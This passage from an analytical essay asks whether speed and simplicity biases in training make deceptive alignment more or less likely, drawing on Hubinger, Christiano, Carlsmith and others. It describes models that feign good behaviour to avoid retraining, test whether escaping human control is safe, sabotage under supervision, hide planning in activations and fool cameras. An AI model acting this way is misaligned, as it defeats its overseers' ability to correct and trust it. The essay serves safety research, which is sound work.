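The first assumption requires a learner to be smaller than every other kind of circuit that solves the tasks. The simplest alternative is a lookup table, which stores an answer for each task. If each stored answer takes 10,000 gates and a learner takes a billion, the two are the same size at 100,000 tasks. With a million tasks, the table needs 10 billion gates while the learner still needs one billion. Hubinger argues without figures that the table is smaller at first but grows with the number of tasks, while the number of gates the learner uses on each task should stay constant.

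A reader objected that lookup tables are not the only alternative. People use machine learning because they don't know how to write a program that recognises images directly, but the smallest circuit doesn't have to be one that anybody knows how to write. It could identify the task and then run a good policy for it. If selecting for small size removes unnecessary reasoning about deception, it should also remove the search and keep only the result.

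Hubinger answered with the example of finding the lowest point of an arbitrary convex (bowl-shaped) function. Even for a large finite set of such functions, he expected something like gradient descent, which repeatedly steps downhill, to be hard to beat. The reader accepted that a table would fail on unlimited inputs but still expected a combination of good heuristics to beat a general learner.

Neither side settled this. The break-even calculation rules out a table that stores each answer separately, but not heuristics that share gates between tasks. If shared heuristics handled all million tasks with 500 million gates, they would be smaller than the billion-gate learner. The convex example makes it plausible that a minimal circuit would search, but that search only finds the minimum of a convex function, which has no goals and cannot deceive anyone. Hubinger's argument needs tasks that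 are varied enough to make learning worthwhile and complex enough for the learned policy to be an agent.

Hubinger thinks many realistic environments could be varied enough. He cites Ortega and colleagues, who wrote in 2019 that learning algorithms can arise "spontaneously" in a model of limited capacity, even when its data come from a single source. Another commenter pointed out that their result is about when data from one source are equivalent to data from several, and that they do not discuss trained models that search. Hubinger agreed about the proof but thought their broader point still applied: a model can learn a learning algorithm even if nobody explicitly gave it a learning task.

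### Gates are not running time

Christiano's question was meant to capture the intuition that the fastest solution is safe, but minimizing a circuit's gates is different from minimizing a program's running time. A computer that stores 100,000 answers in a sorted table can find the right one in about 17 comparisons. If only running time matters, the table can beat a learner that spends a billion steps on each task. A circuit that implements the same table has to contain all the answers, and every gate counts toward its size whether or not the current input needs it.

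The reader who had proposed hard-coding tried to close this gap with a Turing machine that simulates a circuit one gate at a time, so that its running time is proportional to the number of gates. He later withdrew the point because one machine on which the two measures agree need not be typical. Hubinger's 2022 essay explains the difference by noting that the number of gates partly measures description length, so a preference for small circuits already includes some preference for simplicity.

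Under S_Kt, the learner has an even greater advantage. If each of the 100,000 answers takes 1,000 bits to store, the table adds 100 million bits to the program's length. For a learner that runs for a billion steps, the penalty is only 30 bits for running time plus the length of its code. Hubinger's first assumption is therefore easier to satisfy under S_Kt than for circuits.

Abram Demski (2018) had argued in *Exorcizing the speed prior* that searching for an answer has no advantage over storing it under such a prior. Finding an n-bit answer by brute force takes about 2^n steps, which adds n bits to the penalty, the same as storing the answer. Demski assumes that a cleverer search needs built-in knowledge, and that each bit of this knowledge at best halves the search time. An agent that searches for the answer then never has more weight than a program that contains it. Demski calls the argument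 "very fake", and even if it is right, the agent could still have equal weight.

Demski's assumption fails for some ordinary problems. One commenter gave the example of a system of linear equations with 10,000 unknowns, each of which is 0 or 1. Storing the solution takes 10,000 bits. Trying every combination takes up to 2^10,000 steps, which also adds 10,000 bits. Gaussian elimination, the standard method, needs about 10^12 steps, which adds only 40 bits. Even if its code takes 1,000 bits, the total is almost 9,000 bits less than for the stored solution. The commenter thought the assumption was more plausible for NP-hard problems, for which nobody knows a fast general method, but doubted that such problems are a good model of intelligence.

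### Passing the penalty on to inner searches

By 2021 Christiano found Hubinger's argument that minimal circuits can be deceptive reasonably convincing. But he asked whether the search for small circuits causes the deception or only fails to prevent deception that arises elsewhere. In Hubinger's example, the deceptive policy comes from the circuit's inner search, which does not select for small size. If searching for small circuits is itself safe, a designer might get the inner search to use the same method.

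Christiano sketched how this could work. Suppose a safe kind of search performs as well as the unsafe kind, and a designer uses it to find a model that makes long-term forecasts. The model might still run an unsafe search internally and base its forecast on whatever that search finds. Human evaluators cannot wait decades to check the forecast, so they have to judge it by how the model produced it. If they understand why safe search is better, they will trust its forecasts more, and training will push the model towards using safe search. Christiano considered it "totally unclear" whether a penalty on computation could work recursively like this, but plausible enough that Hubinger's counterexample should not discourage people from pursuing the approach.

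Hubinger calls this the problem of "forwarding" the guarantee, because a fast program that searches for other programs would have to favour fast ones too. An analysis from December 2021, written with his guidance, suggested that the search might come to do so without special measures, since gradient descent also adjusts a network's inner search and a penalty on the network's total running time would therefore affect it. This suggestion is weak given the earlier figures of a billion gates for the search and 20,000 for the policy, because a penalty on the total is then almost entirely a penalty on the search.

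In 2022 another researcher mentored by Hubinger spent a summer looking for a prior that forwards, and reported that roughly none of the attempts had worked. The goal was a fixed point, a prior whose highest-scoring search would itself use the same prior. One attempt modelled the inner search as a simple variant of Levin search that runs more and more programs in parallel. The ratio between how often it adds programs and how long it runs them determines how it trades program length against running time. Almost identical ratios can take very different numbers of bits to write down, such as about one for 1/2 and about twelve for 50/101. Because of these jumps, a small change in the outer prior can select a very different inner search, and the researcher could not establish whether a fixed point exists.

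A more successful idea was to require the circuit to be a tree, in which each gate sends its output to only one other gate. Different tasks then cannot share gates, so if the part for one task were larger than necessary, replacing it would shrink the whole circuit. Every part of a minimal tree must therefore be minimal too. This informal argument does seem to extend the guarantee to each part, but a tree can be far larger than a circuit that reuses results. A circuit in which each of 30 stages uses the previous stage's result twice might need only 30 gates, whereas the equivalent tree could need about a billion because it has to recompute a result each time it is used. A tree also cannot contain one learner that serves many tasks, which probably rules out most useful generalisation.

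Other proposals changed what the penalty counts. One would give the model a tool for testing candidate programs and penalize its use only lightly, so that most of the remaining penalty came from running the final program. The model might then disguise other computations as tests to reduce its penalty. Another would have the model write out the program it found and penalize only that program's running time. If the model has already seen the input, it can solve the problem itself and write a program that just prints the answer. Hiding the input prevents this but also keeps the model from tailoring the program to the problem.

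A December 2022 proposal was to measure the final program's running time by retraining the model to stop just before that program starts and comparing the running times before and after retraining. Each training update would require several further training runs, and a deceptive program could fake the point at which it starts.

Hubinger suggests in the 2022 essay that the difficulty may not be specific to speed. Even if a designer selects for simplicity, the simplest search will not necessarily use the designer's measure of simplicity.

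## Do speed and simplicity tell us whether trained networks will be deceptive?

Developers train neural networks with gradient descent rather than by searching for the smallest circuit. They start with random weights (or parameters), the numbers that determine what the network computes, and gradient descent changes these until the network performs well. Many different settings of the weights usually perform well. If some of them produce deceptive models, whether training finds one of those depends on its inductive biases, which are its tendencies to find some solutions rather than others that perform equally well. Hubinger argues that a bias towards simplicity makes deception more likely and a bias towards speed makes it less likely.

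### Short goals and extra reasoning

In *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (2022), Hubinger assumes that training is varied enough to leave only models that fully understand what their designers want. Such a model might have the designers' goal built in, or it might aim to find out what they want and then do it. It might also be deceptive, with an unrelated long-term goal, and behave well because it expects that training would otherwise change it.

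Hubinger treats each model as a world model, a search procedure and a goal. All the models need roughly the same world model and search procedure, so the difference in length comes from the goal. Building in a complicated objective takes many bits, and so does specifying exactly whose wishes count and how to interpret them. A deceptive model can have whatever long-term goal is shortest, such as collecting gold coins. That goal doesn't get longer as the designers' objective gets more complicated, so for a complicated enough objective the deceptive model is the simplest.

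The deceptive model is slower because it must reason from "I want coins" to "I should do what the trainers want" before starting the task. This reasoning happens in the network's activations, the temporary values it computes for each input, so on Hubinger's account it adds running time without lengthening the model's description.

Hubinger doubts that designers could exploit this, because he expects a strong preference for speed to ruin performance. His evidence is an experiment with translation models in which, as model size increased, the error on new text fell, then rose, then fell again, a pattern known as double descent. The error peaked at about the smallest size that fitted the training data almost perfectly, which is the model he thinks a speed prior would pick. But that model also has the fewest parameters of those that fit the data, so the result is equally evidence against preferring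 models with few parameters and doesn't isolate the effect of running time.

All this assumes that training reaches much the same kind of solution every time. If the order in which a model learns things matters more, Hubinger expects deception for a different reason. Early in training, a model picks up rough substitutes for the intended goal. In one experiment, an agent trained to reach a coin that was always at the right-hand edge of the screen learned to go right. Correcting such a substitute takes many small changes with diminishing returns. A single small change may be enough to turn it into a long-term goal, which gives a model that understands training a reason to do everything the trainers want. Hubinger guesses that gradient descent tends towards deception either way, but he doesn't know how strongly. He thinks a 10-bit disadvantage for honest models might be easy to overcome, while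 a 10,000-bit disadvantage might require a fundamentally different way of training.

### How large are the two effects?

In *Scheming AIs* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith tried to estimate how many parameters a deceptive model could save by having a simpler goal. He supposes that a model with a trillion parameters knows at least 10,000 concepts about as complicated as honesty, and that together they use no more than 1% of its parameters. Each concept then takes at most a million parameters, or 0.0001% of the model, so a deceptive model with a trivial goal could save no more than that.

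A deceptive model would probably save far fewer parameters than it takes to represent honesty, because it needs that concept anyway to work out what its trainers reward. An honest model only has to point to the concept, which its world model already contains. If there are 2^50 concepts, an efficient scheme can label each with 50 bits. At one parameter per bit, the honest goal adds at most about 50 parameters to a model with a trillion.

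To estimate the effect on speed, Carlsmith imagines a network with 1,000 layers that performs fewer than 10,000 steps in sequence on each input. If the model takes ten steps to decide to play along with training, and can't start on the task until it has decided, it loses about 0.1% of its computation. That percentage is a thousand times larger than the upper limit on the percentage of parameters saved. But the two percentages measure different resources, and nobody knows their relative importance in training. The loss would be smaller if the model could do this reasoning alongside the task or remember its conclusion.

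Carlsmith expects that deciding to deceive would take a model less computation than checking whether it can safely escape human control, especially if its overseers keep setting traps. A model that checks too rarely may miss its chance, but constant checking leaves less computation for its work. Sabotage under supervision would take still more reasoning, because the model has to avoid getting caught. Carlsmith's best guess is that this extra computation counts against deceptive models more than their simpler goals count in their favor. He also says that both effects could be too small to matter compared with those of ordinary decisions, such as when to stop training.

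He finds one consequence of the simplicity argument hard to believe. If training selects for simple goals strongly enough to cause deception, it should select the simplest long-term goal. That might be to maximise hydrogen, even in a model whose training was entirely about gold coins.

### Penalising length and time together

*The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive* (2022), which grew out of conversations with Hubinger, proposes combining the speed and simplicity biases. It compares three programs. The honest program stores a good approximation of the training objective and pursues it. The "fast deceptive" program stores the same approximation, a different goal, and a test for whether training is over. The "simple deceptive" program stores only its own short goal and works out the training objective again in every episode.

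The fast deceptive program is both longer and slower than the honest one, so it ranks below the honest one under any combination of the two penalties. The simple deceptive program is shorter but slower, so its rank depends on how many steps count as much as one bit. Suppose the training objective takes 10,000 bits to store, the simple goal 100 and the test 500. The programs share a billion steps of computation, the test adds a million and working out the objective adds 100 million. Leaving out what the programs share, the totals in bits are as follows.

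| Program | Total under S_Kt | Total at one bit per 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Fast deceptive | 10,600 | 11,600 |
| Simple deceptive | 100 | 100,100 |

Under S_Kt, the deceptive program's extra 100 million steps, on top of a billion, add only 0.14 bits, so it easily scores better than the longer honest program. The honest program scores better only if the penalty is steeper than about one bit per 10,000 steps. If Carlsmith is right that a goal can point to an existing concept, the honest program's extra 10,000 bits shrink to a few dozen, and a much milder penalty would be enough to favor it.

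According to the proposal, storing a fact should take less computation than deriving it again, since a search has to consider wrong answers too. Demski's argument about the speed prior relied on a similar assumption, which fails for problems with efficient solution methods, such as linear equations. One commenter thought the difference in time might almost disappear, because a capable optimiser already does most of the computation needed to find the objective while solving the task. The reply was that a program whose goal is to do whatever its environment rewards can use the same shortcut, without first connecting it to some other goal. This honest program is therefore still faster, but possibly by very little.

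Another commenter objected to treating a model as a general search procedure with a swappable goal, because nobody knows how to train such a procedure separately from its goals. The commenter also described a model that guards diamonds and learns that its trainers judge it by camera. The model may start fooling the cameras without having any secret goal, and the proposal's author agreed that the argument doesn't cover this case.

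Pressure for speed could even encourage failures that don't involve deception. In the discussion of *Open question*, Dai pointed out that evolution gave humans a liking for tasty food and for friends because they lacked the computing power to work out everything from the goal of leaving descendants. A minimal circuit might rely on similar shortcuts and keep following them where they no longer help. Christiano agreed that the point was important.

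The proposal would apply the combined penalty by starting with a network that can run only a few times before each action and allowing more runs only until it performs well. The honest program should then succeed before the simple deceptive one has enough time. This works only if the increments are small. If the honest program needs 970 steps and the limit rises from 900 to 1,000, a deceptive program that needs 990 also fits. Memory that lasts from one episode to the next also defeats the method, because the model can reason about deception once and reuse the conclusion.

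### A fixed running time

For an input of a given size, one run of an ordinary network from input to output (a forward pass) takes the same number of operations whatever the weights are. Two networks of the same design therefore have the same running time, so a speed prior gives no reason to prefer either. Hubinger acknowledges in the 2022 talk that speed is traditionally "more of a hard cap than a soft bias".

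Extra computation can still reduce performance under this cap. A network with 100 layers that uses five of them to reason about deception has 95 left for its task. If the task needs all 100, performance suffers and gradient descent will tend to remove the extra reasoning. If the task needs only 80, the reasoning fits into the spare layers and gradient descent may leave it unchanged. The pressure against extra reasoning therefore depends on how hard the task is for that particular network, whereas a speed prior penalises every additional step.

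In 2024 Hubinger argued about this with a critic who thought that Solomonoff, speed and circuit priors don't apply to deep learning, because training adjusts the parameters of a single circuit with a fixed structure, size and running time rather than searching over programs or circuits of different lengths. The critic also compared Hubinger's argument that deceptive goals outnumber honest ones to an argument that networks should always overfit, which means fitting their training data but failing on new data. Far more functions overfit than generalise well, yet trained networks often generalise.

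Hubinger replied that counting functions is the wrong calculation, and that any formalism predicting that networks constantly overfit is plainly a bad one. He said he used Kolmogorov complexity because it was simple to reason with, though it was badly wrong about networks in some respects. He added that the formalism was easy to adapt to algorithms of a fixed size. The critic asked for an example.

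*Deep learning is cheap Solomonoff induction* describes how a simplicity prior can arise even when all programs have the same length. Suppose every program is 1,000 bits long and all are equally likely. If a function needs only 100 bits of instructions, the other 900 can take any value, so 2^900 of the 2^1000 programs compute it. Its probability is 2^(−100), just as under the universal prior. A function that needs 120 bits has a probability of 2^(−120), about a million times lower. It remains uncertain how closely a network's weights behave like the bits of a program.

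*Proof idea* sketches an answer for recurrent networks, which apply the same weights repeatedly. Bayesian learning on such a network, which weighs every parameter setting by how well it predicts the data, would be equivalent to Solomonoff induction over programs of limited length, running time and memory. Gradient descent would then be a "cheap bargain bin" approximation to it. If the sketch is right, training resembles the time-limited universal prior that Hutter used, in which programs lose no weight for using all the available time.

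*From SLT to AIT* adds that Solomonoff's usual bound on total prediction error still holds for a uniform prior over fixed-length programs, provided that one of them could have generated the data. The bound holds however the inputs are chosen, so it still applies when they change between training and deployment. However, it covers the weighted average of all the programs, whereas developers deploy one trained network. As with Christiano's malign prior, a bound on total error also doesn't rule out a rare error at an important moment.

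In the 2024 exchange, Hubinger conceded in turn that he no longer thought a circuit prior might rule out deceptive alignment, and that finding any prior that would do so seemed well out of reach. He had become more hopeful about experiments such as Sleeper Agents, which trained models to have hidden harmful behaviour to see whether safety training would remove it.

### Weight sharing

Much of a network's preference for short descriptions may come from its design, particularly the weight sharing that Christiano mentioned. An image network, for instance, often applies the same small set of weights at every position. If it applies a million weights at 1,000 positions, it does as much computation as it would with a billion separate weights, but training has to find only a million numbers. Reusing weights therefore adds computation without lengthening the description.

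If a network shared no weights, every additional operation would need its own, so counting parameters would be much closer to counting gates. Christiano's intuition that minimal circuits are safe would then apply more directly, but still only to a network close to the minimum size.

Christiano also suspects that the prior built into neural networks causes a problem like the one with the universal prior. A broad prior over networks fits the world poorly, so a network that works out a better prior may predict better than one that models the data directly. He expects the simplest networks of this kind to pursue goals, and many different goals would lead them to predict well while someone is checking. He calls this a huge theoretical obstruction but leaves open how serious it will be in practice.

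### Experiments on simplicity

Part of the evidence comes from untrained networks. Carlsmith cites work by Chris Mingard and colleagues, who found that random weights are more likely to produce simple functions than complicated ones. They also treat gradient descent as roughly equivalent to drawing random weights until a network fits the training data. If that is accurate, the bias toward simple functions largely carries over to trained networks.

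The theory behind this work uses the "Levin bound", which is named after the same Leonid Levin but is unrelated to Kt. For a suitable map from random parameters to functions, the probability of a function f is at most about 2^(−aK(f)), where K(f) is its Kolmogorov complexity and a is a constant that depends on the map. The bound depends on description length and not on running time. Because it is only an upper bound, it implies that common functions are simple, but a simple function can still be rare, and a good learner needs the useful simple functions to be common.

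Experiments on Boolean data, where every input is a string of zeros and ones, show that the strength of the bias towards simple functions depends on how developers set up the network. With a small enough spread in the initial weights, a is about 1, so ten extra bits of complexity lower the bound by a factor of 1,024. A larger spread reduces a. At a = 0.5, the same ten bits lower the bound by a factor of only 32, and these networks generalise poorly. Weight decay, a common method that shrinks weights during training, strengthens the bias again.

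Fink's *Why AI works* (2026) derives a similar bias without referring to gradient descent. It shows that repeatedly applying simple logical rules in a fully connected structure produces simple output functions exponentially more often than complicated ones. This suggests that the bias is quite general, but it concerns the functions these structures compute, and two models that behave identically in training can have different goals.

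Gradient descent also differs from random sampling. Some settings of a network's weights hard-code a pseudorandom function, which looks random but follows a fixed rule, so random sampling gives such functions some probability. Gradient descent practically never finds them, because a partly correct version provides no useful gradient. Two settings of the weights that compute the same function can also respond differently to further training. This supports the view of deep learning as program synthesis, in which training gradually assembles a program inside the network, and the path training takes matters as well as the length of the finished program.

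Singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics for models in which many parameter settings do the same thing, offers a more exact notion of simplicity. Roughly, a solution is simple if its weights can vary in many ways without making it much worse. Unused neurons and redundant connections make a solution simpler in this sense. In at least one setting, error correction while the program runs does too, because a program that repairs its own mistakes can tolerate more changes to its parameters. Error correction usually takes extra steps, so a bias towards this kind of simplicity can favour slower programs, the opposite of what a speed prior favours.

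Researchers find a preference for simple functions under many measures of complexity, which makes it difficult to tell which measure training follows. This matters for deception because, if training favours short code, a model can work out its deceptive strategy at run time with almost no added complexity. If training instead favours small circuits or few active parameters, the machinery for that reasoning also counts as complexity, and Hubinger's simplicity argument is much weaker.

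### Reasoning models

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, so their running time varies. Each token, a word or piece of a word, requires another forward pass. Some training methods subtract a small amount from the reward for every token, which penalizes running time in proportion to its length. For long computations, this penalty is much steeper than the logarithmic one in Kt.

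Hubinger anticipated something like this in 2022, when he described written reasoning as a possible source of "average speed bias". A limit on a network's size restricts the longest computation it can do on any input, whereas a penalty on the length of its written reasoning rewards it for finishing each input as quickly as possible. He expected such a penalty to discourage deception on easy inputs, where a direct answer is shorter. On inputs that require long, complicated reasoning anyway, deception might still be the easiest way to do well, so a model could be deceptive on only some inputs. He did not claim that the penalty would generalise well.

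The size of the penalty also matters. Suppose a correct answer gets a reward of 1 and each token reduces the reward by 0.0001. Using twenty tokens to decide to deceive lowers the reward by 0.002, so it increases the expected reward overall only if it raises the chance of a correct answer by more than 0.2 percentage points. If it doesn't raise that chance at all, training favors removing those tokens, but the 0.002 penalty is a weak signal compared with the difference of 1 between a right and a wrong answer.

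Penalizing the length of a model's written reasoning may not reduce how much it reasons. A forward pass takes the same amount of compute whatever the network computes in it, so a model can avoid the penalty by deliberating in its activations instead of in text, as far as its layers allow. Training might also store the conclusion "do well in training" in the weights, leaving the model with no reasoning to write down. Carlsmith suggests making models plan in writing that humans can read, to make scheming more of a disadvantage. A length penalty works against that suggestion because it rewards the model for writing down less of its planning.
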